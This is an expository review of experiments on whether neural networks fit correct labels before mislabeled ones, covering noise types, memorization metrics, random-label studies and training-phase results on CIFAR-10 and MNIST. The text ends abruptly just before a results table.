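# Do neural networks fit correct labels before wrong ones? The experimental evidence

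## Mislabeled examples and how their fitting is measured

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in training data, such as "dog" on a photograph of a cat. Since the late 2010s, researchers have reported that neural networks trained on a mixture of right and wrong labels tend to fit the right ones first and the wrong ones later. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, called the first stage "early learning" and the second "memorization". Several methods for training on imperfect data rely on this order. The evidence for it depends a good deal on how researchers introduce the wrong labels and what they measure.

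### Classifiers, losses and epochs

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or horse. A neural network does this with layers of simple units whose connections have adjustable numbers called weights. The last layer produces a score for each class, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights to make the predictions agree with the labels in a training set.

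The adjustment needs a number for the disagreement between prediction and label, and that number is the loss. The obvious candidate is a count of mistakes. Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes for graduate students, explains why this does not work: a tiny change in the weights almost never flips a prediction, so the count stays flat and gives no hint about which way to move. The usual replacement is the cross-entropy loss, which for an input $x$ is

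$$L = -\ln p(\text{given label} \mid x).$$

If the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to the given label (the one in the training set), the loss is about 0.1. If it assigns 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The loss uses only the given label, even when that label is wrong. A cat photograph labeled "dog" therefore has a very high loss once the network confidently recognizes a cat, and training pushes the network towards predicting "dog".

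Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples. The learning rate scales the size of the shift. An epoch is one full pass over the training set. For example, 1,000 training examples in batches of 50 make 20 updates per epoch (Google, *Machine Learning Glossary*). Experiments on label noise often run for hundreds of epochs and sometimes for more than a thousand. "Early" and "late" refer to how many epochs have passed.

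Wrong labels arise in practice because people collect labels cheaply, from online queries or crowdsourcing, and because some inputs are ambiguous. The order of fitting is hard to study on such a dataset because nobody knows exactly which labels are wrong. Experimenters therefore start with a dataset whose labels people have already checked, change some of the labels by a known rule, and keep the originals so they can identify the errors. They can then vary the amount or kind of error while holding the images, the network and the training procedure fixed. However, artificial errors may not resemble the errors people make.

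### Three kinds of label noise

Each training example has a true class $y$ and a given label $\tilde y$. The example is mislabeled if the two differ and clean if they agree. The noise rate is the share of training examples that the experimenter selects for relabeling. Kinds of noise differ in how the experimenter relabels the selected examples.

Under uniform noise, also called symmetric noise, each selected example gets a class drawn at random with equal probability. Under class-dependent noise, the wrong label depends only on the true class. The most common version in experiments is pair-flip noise, where all mislabeled examples from one class get the same wrong label. The table shows how uniform and pair-flip noise change the labels of 100 images from each of four classes at a noise rate of 30%, with the uniform draw restricted to the three wrong classes.

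| True class | Uniform: cat | dog | deer | horse | Pair-flip: cat | dog | deer | horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 10 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| deer | 10 | 10 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| horse | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

Both halves have 30 errors per row, but in the pair-flip half they all fall in a single wrong class. With pair-flip noise, the wrong class therefore becomes the most common label once the noise rate passes 50%, while with uniform noise over ten classes the true class stays the most common label until 90% of the labels are wrong. Some class-dependent recipes mislabel only some of the classes, giving each the label of a similar-looking class. *Reliable Label Correction is a Good Booster* (2022), for example, relabels cats as dogs, deer as horses and birds as airplanes.

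With input-dependent noise, the chance and the kind of error can vary from one example to the next. The probability of the given label is $P(\tilde y \mid x, y)$, whereas the other two kinds of noise need only $P(\tilde y \mid y)$. A single confusion table is therefore not enough for a dataset, and the recipe in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) gives every example its own row of probabilities. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, give the example of a dog photograph that loses contrast until little more than the silhouette remains. Because cats have a similar silhouette, "cat" becomes a likely wrong label for that photograph, though it remains unlikely for a sharp picture of the same dog.

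This difference affects what "memorize" can mean. Under uniform and class-dependent noise, nothing in a cat photograph indicates whether it is mislabeled, so a network that returns "dog" for exactly the cats labeled "dog" must have learned something specific to each of them. Under input-dependent noise, the errors follow a pattern, such as blurry dogs being labeled as cats. A network that reproduces these wrong labels may have memorized each example or learned the pattern.

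### What "40% noise" means

Uniform noise comes in two versions, and papers do not always make clear which one they use. In the first, the experimenter draws the replacement label from all the classes, so the label may stay the same. In the second, the experimenter draws only from the wrong classes. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) calls them "symm-inc" and "symm-exc", for including and excluding the true label.

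Take ten classes and a noise rate of 40%. With a draw from all ten, one selected example in ten gets its own class back, so 4 of every 40 selected labels stay correct and 36% of the training set ends up wrong. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, state the general rule: if the experimenter selects a share $p$ and there are $K$ classes, the expected share of wrong labels is

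$$p - \frac{p}{K}.$$

When new labels are drawn from all ten classes, selecting a share $p$ of 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the examples makes 18, 36, 54, 72 or 90% of the labels wrong. When they are drawn from the other nine classes, selecting 40% makes 40% wrong. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) uses "noise rate" for the share that ends up wrong, whereas other papers use it for the share selected.

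The second version also gives a little information about the true class. A replacement label drawn from the other nine classes is never the true class, so it rules out one of the ten possibilities. This provides about 0.15 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a label known to be correct. A replacement drawn from all ten classes provides no information, because the draw doesn't depend on the true class.

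At moderate noise rates, it hardly matters whether replacement labels are drawn from all ten classes or only from the nine wrong ones, because drawing from all ten at 40% produces statistically the same dataset as drawing from the other nine at 36%. The difference matters at a rate of 100%. Drawing from all ten then gives random labels, which contain no information about the classes even though a tenth of them are right by chance. Drawing from the other nine makes every label wrong, but a network can still learn from these "complementary labels" because each one correctly rules out a class, as in "this is not a 7". In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, a study of small fully connected networks, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) warn that experiments that draw only from the wrong classes as a stand-in for random labels may be studying a learnable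 task.

### Three curves

The training-set accuracy that most software reports is of little use here, because it counts agreement with the given labels and lumps clean and mislabeled examples together. The remedy is to follow the two groups separately. Let $\hat y_i(t)$ be the network's prediction for training example $i$ after epoch $t$, let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of clean examples and $\mathcal{W}$ the set of mislabeled ones. The accuracy on clean examples is

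$$A(t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i(t) = y_i],$$

where the symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. On the mislabeled examples there are two things to count. The memorized fraction is the share on which the network predicts the wrong given label,

$$M(t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{W}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{W}} \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i(t) = \tilde y_i],$$

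and the true-class fraction is the share on which it predicts the correct class in spite of the label:

$$R(t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{W}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{W}} \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i(t) = y_i].$$

The definitions follow Baygorrea and Gomes, who took the split from Liu and colleagues. $M$ and $R$ need not add up to one, because the network may predict "horse" for a cat mislabeled "dog". Liu and colleagues plotted such predictions as a third group. With two classes there is no third group, so $R = 1 - M$.

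If a share $r$ of the training set is mislabeled, the ordinary training accuracy is $(1-r)A + rM$, where $A$ is the share of clean examples fitted and $M$ is the share of wrong labels fitted. When $r$ is 40%, a training accuracy of 60% could mean that the network has fitted every clean example and no wrong labels, or that it has fitted 80% of the clean examples and 30% of the wrong labels, since $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. These cases give different answers about the order of fitting, and only separate curves for $A$ and $M$ can distinguish them. The ambiguity disappears at the end of training if the network reaches interpolation, the point at which it fits nearly all given labels, including the wrong ones. Baygorrea and Gomes set the threshold for interpolation at 99.9%.

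All three curves require the true classes of the training examples. For a dataset with natural errors, someone has to relabel the data first.

### The chance level

A network can predict an example's wrong label without having memorized anything about that example. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 cats and pair-flip noise labels 400 of them "dog". Early in training, the network still confuses the two animals and predicts "dog" for 250 of the cats. If this confusion is unrelated to which cats are mislabeled, about 100 of the 400 mislabeled cats will be among the 250. The memorized fraction is then about 25%, even though the network treats mislabeled cats no differently from the others.

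This value is the chance level, the memorized fraction to expect if predictions did not depend on which examples were mislabeled. Baygorrea and Gomes define it by

$$M_{\text{chance}}(t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{W}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{W}} m_{y_i}(\tilde y_i, t),$$

where $m_y(k,t)$ is the share of all training examples of true class $y$ that the network assigns to class $k$. In the example every term in the sum is $m_{\text{cat}}(\text{dog}) = 0.25$.

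Now let the network predict "dog" for 160 of the 400 mislabeled cats and for 90 of the 600 clean ones. The total is still 250, so the chance level is still 25%, but the memorized fraction has risen to 40%. The corrected measure subtracts the chance level and rescales what is left,

$$\kappa(t) = \frac{M(t) - M_{\text{chance}}(t)}{1 - M_{\text{chance}}(t)},$$

which here gives $0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2$.

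Under uniform noise, the correction is usually small once the network has learned something. If the network misclassifies 9% of each class and spreads the mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes, the chance level is 1%. The correction is large when the network tends to make the same mistakes as the noise, as with cats and dogs above. It is also large while the network is still guessing, when the chance level is about 10% for ten classes. Ignoring the correction is mainly a problem for claims about timing, because a rule such as "memorization begins when $M$ first reaches 10%" can be met in the first epoch just because cats look like dogs.

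An alternative that in principle needs no correction is the mutual information between the prediction and the given label, conditional on the true class. It measures how much the network's output for a particular cat helps in guessing that cat's given label. For uniform and class-dependent noise it is zero, apart from sampling error, whenever the predictions do not depend on which examples were mislabeled. It also detects cases that $M$ misses, such as a network that answers "horse" for exactly those cats whose given label is "dog". However, it is harder to interpret, because a value of one half, after scaling to run from 0 to 1, does not mean that the network has memorized half the wrong labels.

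### Three claims inside "clean before noisy"

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, describe a "usual dynamical picture" in which a network first learns the structure that examples share, later fits the labels that the inputs cannot predict, and from then on gets worse on new data. The phrase "clean before noisy" often refers to this whole picture, which contains at least three claims that each need separate evidence.

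The clean-first order is the claim that, on the training set, $A(t)$ rises before $M(t)$ does. The true-class phase is the stronger claim that $R(t)$ exceeds one half for some period, meaning the network predicts the true class for most mislabeled examples. The early peak is the claim that accuracy on a held-out test set, scored against true classes, reaches a maximum before the network fits the wrong labels and then falls.

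Any of them could hold without the other two:

- The clean-first order could hold alone if a network fitted the clean examples first but scattered its predictions for the mislabeled ones over many classes, and if its test accuracy then stayed level while it fitted the wrong labels.
- The true-class phase could hold alone if a network began by fitting wrong labels, later dropped them in favor of a general rule that gave most mislabeled examples their true class, and kept that rule to the end of training with test accuracy at its highest.
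- The early peak could hold alone if test accuracy climbed to 30% and then declined while $A$ and $M$ rose in step from the first epoch and $R$ never came near one half.

Different training methods rely on different claims. Sample selection, as Liu and colleagues explain, treats examples with a high loss early in training as probably mislabeled, which makes sense if the network fits clean examples first. Label correction replaces given labels with the network's early predictions, so it depends on those predictions being right for mislabeled examples. Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted every example, which helps only if test accuracy peaks before that point.

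To examine that last question on its own, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová track two errors, one on new inputs scored against the true rule and one on the training examples with random labels. They define the best stopping time as the time, possibly infinite, at which the first error is lowest. The second error is close to $1 - M$ but not identical, because it covers every example with a random label, including those whose random label happens to be correct. With two classes, half of the random labels are correct.

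## Training on real labels compared with training on random labels

Researchers studied networks trained on fully random labels before anyone tracked clean and mislabeled examples separately. A network can reproduce random labels only by storing something about the individual inputs. These studies gave the field a working definition of memorization as what a network does when the labels follow no pattern.

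### Networks can fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained each network once on the original labels and once on random ones, keeping everything else the same, including the learning rate. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10 they compared convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters, with fully connected ones, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer. The accuracies below are percentages from runs without weight decay or data augmentation, two common measures against overfitting.

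| Network | Weights (millions) | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1.74 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1.21 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

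All four networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new images. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without retuning. A network that generalizes well on real labels is therefore large enough to memorize its whole training set, so its size alone cannot explain why it doesn't memorize the real labels.

Training on random labels took longer than training on real labels by only a "small constant factor", although Zhang and colleagues had expected it to fail or slow down badly. The loss stayed flat for a while and then fell quickly. When they randomized only some of the labels, training took longer as the share grew. When they instead kept the real labels and replaced each image with random pixels, the network began to fit sooner than it did with random labels on real photographs. This may be because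 random-pixel images differ from one another more than photographs of the same kind of object do, which makes them easier to tell apart.

### Easy and hard examples after one epoch

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, used training on random data as their reference for memorization and checked whether training on real data looks the same. They made the random data by replacing either the labels with random ones or the inputs with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as the real inputs.

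Their first experiment is based on the idea that every example should be about equally hard for a network that memorizes, whereas a network that uses patterns should do better on examples that fit the patterns well. They trained a fully connected network for a single epoch 100 times, with new starting weights and a new data order each time. For each of 1,000 examples, they counted the runs that got it wrong. If all examples were equally hard and each run had a probability $p$ of getting any one of them right, the number of correct runs per example would follow a binomial distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{100\,p(1-p)}$, which is at most 5 runs.

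With real data the spread was far larger. The network classified many examples correctly in almost every run and others incorrectly in almost every run. With noise inputs, the counts closely matched the binomial curve. With random labels on real images, the examples differed much less than in real data, but more than chance would produce. Arpit and colleagues took this as a sign that the network uses some shared patterns even when the labels are random.

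### Agreement between separately trained networks

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet and recorded for every epoch which images each copy classified correctly. After a few epochs, most images were classified correctly by either all the copies or none of them, and images moved from the second group to the first as training went on. They scored each image by how early the copies learned it. The scores from two separate groups of 13 copies had a correlation of 0.99, and the scores from ResNet-50 and the much weaker AlexNet had a correlation of 0.87. When they shuffled the labels of a small set of mammal photographs and trained 100 networks on it, all the networks fitted the shuffled labels, but each seemed to learn the images in its own order.

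Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, disagree on this last point. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and divided the number of images that all five got right by the number that at least one got right. With random labels this ratio rose more slowly than with true labels, but it still rose clearly above the lowest value that the networks' accuracies allow. That minimum is a weak standard, because five networks that are each 80% accurate and make independent mistakes would score about 33%, while the minimum is zero. Pliushch and colleagues report that agreement in their experiments also exceeds the level expected of independent networks. The two groups used different images, networks and measures, so the conflict is unresolved. A weak common order under random labels would fit what Arpit and colleagues saw after one epoch.

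Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, found that networks trained on true labels ended up more alike than networks trained on random labels. They trained two copies of VGG11 (a convolutional network), a deeper variant and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, first with true labels and then with random ones. To compare two networks, they trained an image generator on the same photographs and searched for the generated image that the first network scored highest for a class such as "ship". They then fed this image to the second network and measured how far its class probabilities differed from those of the first. Averaged over all ten classes, the difference was very small among networks trained on true labels, even between different architectures, but large among networks trained on random labels, even between two copies that differed only in their starting weights. With partly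 random labels, the difference grew with the noise level.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, repeated the comparison on real test images with 20 copies of a convolutional network per condition. The copies trained on random labels ended up agreeing almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, each copy grew more confident during training, but the copies disagreed with each other more and more. This rules out the idea that a memorizing network gives each new image the label of the most similar training image, by some measure of similarity that all copies share, because the copies would then agree on new images too.

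Part of this contrast follows from accuracy alone. Two networks that are both 84% accurate on new images must agree on at least 68% of them, while training on random labels puts no such constraint on new images. The agreement results are therefore strong evidence that networks trained on real labels converge on the same function, but they add little about how any one network gets there. Attri and Guth also found that copies trained on random labels disagreed somewhat less on test images than networks choosing their answers independently would, while copies trained on random pixels came close to that level. Real photographs thus seem to give networks something in common even when the labels are random.

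### How much each example affects the loss

A network that memorizes depends on every single training example, because no example stands in for another. A network that has learned a rule could lose many of its examples and hardly change. To measure this dependence, Arpit and colleagues calculated how much a small change to a training input $x$ would alter the loss $L_t$ after $t$ updates. The input affects the later loss indirectly, by way of the updates to the weights. Averaged over $T$ updates, this "loss-sensitivity" is

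$$\bar g_x = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial x} \right\rVert_1 ,$$

where the bars stand for the sum of the absolute values over all pixels. Calculating it means tracing the gradient back through every training step, so they used a tiny network with two layers of 16 units and 1,000 handwritten digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels.

They summarized the spread of $\bar g_x$ over the $n$ training examples with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

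$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |\bar g_i - \bar g_j|}{2n \sum_i \bar g_i}.$$

The Gini coefficient of sensitivity is 0 if all examples have the same sensitivity. It would be 0.9 if 100 of 1,000 examples shared all the sensitivity equally. On real digits, a few examples had high sensitivity and the rest had little. On random inputs, nearly all examples had high sensitivity. We would expect this if the network memorizes random data and learns patterns from real data.

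However, a variant of the experiment complicates that interpretation. Arpit and colleagues also gave every example its own class, so the network had to identify each of the 1,000 digits individually. No rule about digits can do this, yet the results on real digits still differed from those on random inputs. Some of the difference must therefore come from the inputs themselves and would appear even if the network memorized in both cases. Arpit and colleagues conclude that the network probably does not memorize on real data, or at least not in the same way as on random data.

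### Training time as the dataset and the network grow

Arpit and colleagues next measured how many epochs a fully connected network needs to reach 100% training accuracy when a share of the inputs is replaced with noise and the labels are left alone. They varied the number of examples with 4,096 units per layer, then varied the number of units with 50,000 examples. More examples or fewer units always slowed training, but much more so when the dataset contained noise. They attribute this to a new real example mostly repeating what the network has already learned, while a new noise example is one more thing to store.

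The experiments by Attri and Guth point the other way. They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with 3,125 to 50,000 images and counted the epochs until training accuracy reached 95%. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, the number of epochs fell as the dataset grew, and it did so even for random labels and random pixels. The formula

$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

fitted the results well for $n$ training examples. The constant $b$ was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions. The constant $a$ was 10.3 epochs for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. With $b$ at 75,000, the formula gives 34 epochs for true labels and 59 for random labels on the smallest subset, and 12 and 36 on the full dataset.

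Multiplying the formula by $n$ gives $an + b$, the total number of examples the network has to process, counting repeats. The term $b$ comes to about 700 updates at the batch size of 108 and looks like a fixed amount of initial training that does not depend on the labels. Beyond that, each additional example requires about 35 passes if its label is random, compared with 10 if its label is true. On this reading, the number of epochs falls as the dataset grows because the initial training is spread over more examples. Attri and Guth leave the mechanism open, and they ran each configuration only once.

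The two results may be compatible. Attri and Guth also varied the width of their network and found that the width needed to fit random labels grows roughly as $n^{0.4}$, so doubling the dataset requires a network about a third wider. A network of fixed width must therefore fail to memorize once the dataset is large enough, and its training time has to rise before that. Their formula describes a network with spare capacity. The network in the older study may have been closer to its limit, although the two studies also differ in architecture and in how they randomized the data. When Attri and Guth raised the batch size and learning rate along with the dataset size, the random-pixel runs on the three largest subsets did not finish memorizing within 100 epochs. A rise in epochs with dataset size is therefore not a reliable sign of memorization. The gap between true and random labels is more reliable,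 since it appears at every dataset size they tried.

### The critical sample ratio

The last measure is about the shape of what a network has learned. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more per class, and a network that has to give similar images unrelated labels needs many small regions. Most images then lie close to a boundary. Arpit and colleagues call an image $x$ a critical sample if there is some altered image $\hat x$ that the network assigns to a different class, although no pixel differs by more than $r$:

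$$\arg\max_i f_i(\hat x) \neq \arg\max_i f_i(x), \qquad \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_\infty \le r,$$

where $f_i$ is the network's score for class $i$. The critical sample ratio is the share of images for which a search finds such an $\hat x$. They set $r$ to 0.3 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255, which is far too small a change for a person to see. The search moves the image step by step in the direction that changes the network's output, with some random noise added so that it does not get stuck. It can miss an altered image that exists, so the ratio is a lower estimate.

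They measured the ratio on held-out CIFAR-10 images after each epoch. It was much higher for networks trained on random labels or random inputs than for those trained on real data, and it increased in all three cases before leveling off. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) reports a similar result for training images. Networks trained on true and random labels can reach a similar loss, but those trained on random labels reach it with larger weights, and their training examples lie much closer to the decision boundaries after adjusting for weight size.

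### From "random labels can only be memorized" to "patterns first"

Arpit and colleagues conclude that networks learn simple patterns before they memorize. Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the labels are unrelated to the inputs, a network can only fit them by memorizing individual examples.
2. Training on random data therefore shows what memorization looks like.
3. Training on real data looks different. Some examples are reliably easy, few examples have a large effect on the loss, additional data slows training less, and fewer images lie near a boundary.
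4. So networks do not fit real data by memorizing each example separately, and must be using patterns that examples share.
5. What a network has learned becomes more complex as training goes on, and when only some of the labels are random, validation accuracy peaks before the network has fitted them.
6. So networks use the patterns first and memorize later.

The comparisons of real with random data support the claim that networks use patterns, but not the claim that they learn patterns before memorizing. The evidence for that order comes only from the growth in complexity and the partly random datasets. The growth in complexity is weak evidence by itself, because the critical sample ratio also rises when the labels are completely random and there is no pattern to learn first.

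Random labels took only slightly longer to fit than true labels in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. If memorizing is nearly as fast as learning, it is unclear why a network would put it off. Attri and Guth's numbers put the difference at a factor of about three on all of CIFAR-10. That is small enough for memorization to be feasible, but it leaves a long stretch of training in which the fitting of true labels could be complete and the fitting of random labels barely under way. The course of training also differs. Gu and Tresp describe a "hunting stage" with random labels, several epochs in which accuracy hardly moves, while with true labels it rises from the start. They suggest that similar images with different labels push the weights in opposite directions, so the updates partly cancel.

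Another objection is that networks learn about the inputs even when the labels are random, so training on random labels is not memorization alone. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 different images with real labels. The network learned the second set faster than a fresh one did, even after the researchers scaled its weights back to their original size. They traced much of the gain to the first layer, where training aligns the directions in which the filters vary most with characteristic directions of variation in small image patches. They proved that random labels must produce this kind of alignment for Gaussian inputs. In a small network, drawing new filters at random from a distribution with the same covariance gave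 almost the whole benefit. However, with different starting weights and a different number of random classes, training on random labels slowed the later task, because units in the later layers had become specialized and stopped responding to new images.

This weakens the second step of the argument more than the fourth. A network trained on random labels still has to memorize them, but it also learns regularities in the images, so its training doesn't show memorization alone. That should make the two kinds of training look more alike, yet they still differ. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports one such difference in the weights of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. The inner layers transform their input along only a few directions after training on true labels, and along many more after training on random labels.

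All of these experiments compare two separate networks, which is their most important limitation for label noise. Knowing that one network learns real labels in 12 epochs and another memorizes random labels in 36 does not show what a single network does when its training set contains both. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes a related point, that training directly on random labels shows that a network can memorize but not how memorization interacts with generalization on real tasks. Only a mixed training set can settle the order. Baygorrea and Gomes, for example, used one and saw memorization begin around epochs 10 to 12, well after the network had found the true class of most mislabeled examples.

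There is a theoretical link between the two situations. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) analyzes very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained with small steps. Take two classes and write the training labels as a list $y$ of $+1$s and $-1$s. A fixed matrix, calculated from the inputs alone, has directions $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and after $k$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ the error that remains along $v_i$ is approximately

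$$(1 - \eta\lambda_i)^k \, (v_i^\top y).$$

After 50 steps, less than 1% of the error along direction $i$ is left if $\eta\lambda_i$ is 0.1, but 95% is left if it is 0.001. In the paper's measurements, true labels lie mostly along the directions with large eigenvalues, while random labels are spread almost evenly over all of them. This explains why a network fits true labels faster.

The formula also covers a mixture, because the network's response to a sum of two label lists is the sum of its responses to each. Suppose each label has an independent probability $q$ of being flipped, with $q$ below one half. The given labels are then

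$$\tilde y = (1 - 2q)\,y + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random and averages to zero. The first term is a scaled-down copy of the true labels and lies along the fast directions. The second is spread over all directions, so most of it takes much longer to fit. Midway through training, the network's output on most examples has the sign of $y$, which means that it predicts the true class even where the given label is wrong. Within this theory, then, the difference in speed between two networks does translate into an order within one.

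The step requires the matrix to stay nearly fixed during training, which is a fair approximation for extremely wide networks and a worse one for those that people normally use. It also requires the true labels to lie along the fast directions, which depends on the task. In modular arithmetic, where a network learns sums that wrap around like hours on a clock, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks fit the wrong labels first.

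## Clean and mislabeled examples tracked in the same training run

Researchers test what a network fits first by mixing correct and wrong labels in one training set and following a single run. Arpit and colleagues did this in 2017 but recorded only overall accuracy. Later studies tracked clean and mislabeled examples separately.

### Validation accuracy on partly random labels

Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to 20 to 80% of the training examples in CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. They then trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a fully connected one on MNIST. Throughout training, they measured accuracy on held-out validation images and on the training set, using the labels the network was given, including the random ones.

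On both datasets, validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the network fit the random labels. With more randomized labels, both the peak and the final validation accuracy were lower. The critical sample ratio rose steeply as validation accuracy fell.

The experiment shows the early peak directly, but the clean-first order has to be inferred from high validation accuracy at low training accuracy. A network should do at least as well on clean training images as on new images, so validation accuracy is a lower bound on $A$, the accuracy on clean examples. Suppose that 40% of the labels are wrong, training accuracy is 60% and validation accuracy is 90%. The clean examples then contribute at least $0.6 \times 0.9 = 54$ points of the training accuracy. The mislabeled examples contribute at most 6 points, so $M$, the fraction of them memorized, is at most $0.06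 / 0.4 = 15\%$.

### Separate curves for the two groups

In 2020, Liu and colleagues measured this directly instead of inferring it. They trained ResNet-34, a convolutional network with 34 layers, on CIFAR-10 after relabeling 40% of the images at random. Some random labels matched the true class, so about 36% of the labels were wrong. For clean images, they plotted the shares that the network classified correctly and incorrectly. For mislabeled images, they plotted the fraction $R$ that the network assigned to the true class, the fraction $M$ that it assigned to the wrong label it was trained on, and the share that it assigned to any other class.

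The network first learned to predict the true classes of the clean images and of many mislabeled ones. Later $M$ rose, and the network ended up predicting the wrong labels for the mislabeled images. Liu and colleagues write that the early phase covered "many" mislabeled images, and elsewhere a subset, which is a weaker claim than the majority that a true-class phase requires.

They explain the two stages through the gradient of the cross-entropy loss,

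$$\nabla L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i\,(p_i - \tilde y_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the list of predicted probabilities for example $i$, $\tilde y_i$ is a list with a 1 for the given label and 0 elsewhere, and $J_i$ describes how the weights affect the network's scores for that example. The label enters only through the difference $p_i - \tilde y_i$.

Suppose a training set has 100 cat photographs, 64 labeled "cat" and 4 labeled with each of the nine other classes. An untrained network gives "cat" a probability of about 0.1, so the "cat" entry of the difference between prediction and label is about $0.1 - 1 = -0.9$ for each clean photograph and $+0.1$ for each mislabeled one. These sum to $-54$, which strongly pushes the network towards "cat" for all 100 photographs. Once the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.64 for every photograph, the clean photographs contribute $64 \times (-0.36)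 \approx -23$ and the mislabeled ones $36 \times 0.64 \approx +23$. The contributions cancel, so the network can then lower the loss only by treating individual cats differently, which means memorizing labels.

The ResNet-34 curves fit this account. Liu and colleagues plotted the size of the same entry for both groups. It was larger for the clean examples early in training and larger for the mislabeled examples afterwards.

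Depth isn't necessary for this behavior. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a linear classifier trained on two clusters of points in 100 dimensions, with 40% of the labels flipped. They also proved that, when the clusters are tight and there are nearly as many dimensions as examples, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent first predicts the true classes of the mislabeled points more accurately than it did at the start, and eventually memorizes every wrong label. This improvement is again a weaker result than a true-class phase.

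### Three phases in a two-class task

Lin and Bradic (2021), in *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins*, divide training into three phases. They flipped 20% of the labels in each class, trained ResNet-18 to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over ten runs of 100 epochs.

- In the learning phase, epochs 1 to 20, test accuracy rose and $M$ fell. With two classes, a network that guesses has an $M$ of about 50%, so a fall means that it was moving towards the true class.
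- In the apex phase, epochs 20 to 40, test accuracy stopped improving. $M$ stayed near its minimum for about ten epochs and then began to rise.
- In the memorization phase, epochs 40 to 100, $M$ rose faster and test accuracy fell. Much of the rise in $M$ came after epoch 75, when the training schedule cut the learning rate to a tenth.

At epoch 20 of this two-class task, the network assigned most mislabeled images to their true class, so $R$ exceeded one half. In the apex phase, $M$ was already rising while test accuracy was still level, so memorization can start before test accuracy declines.

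Lin and Bradic then tested whether the network's disagreement with a wrong label lasts. After a warm-up period, they permanently removed every training image whose given label the network had failed to predict for several epochs in a row. In an easy task, trucks versus cars with 20% of labels flipped, only about 10% of the mislabeled images remained a few epochs later, along with almost all the clean ones. In a harder task, cats versus dogs with 40% noise and unequal flip rates for the two classes, the procedure removed only half of the mislabeled images and up to 15% of the clean ones.

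### Ten runs at each noise rate

Baygorrea and Gomes give the most detailed numbers. Their network takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit as input, has two hidden layers of 512 units each, and contains 669,706 weights. They trained it with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Training ran for 200 epochs in batches of 256, with a constant learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay.

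They relabeled 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the digits in each class and always drew the new label from the nine wrong classes, so the noise rate equals the share of wrong labels. They ran each rate ten times, with new starting weights, data order and label errors each time. The table gives averages over the ten runs, and its last three columns give the epoch at which $M$ reached each level.

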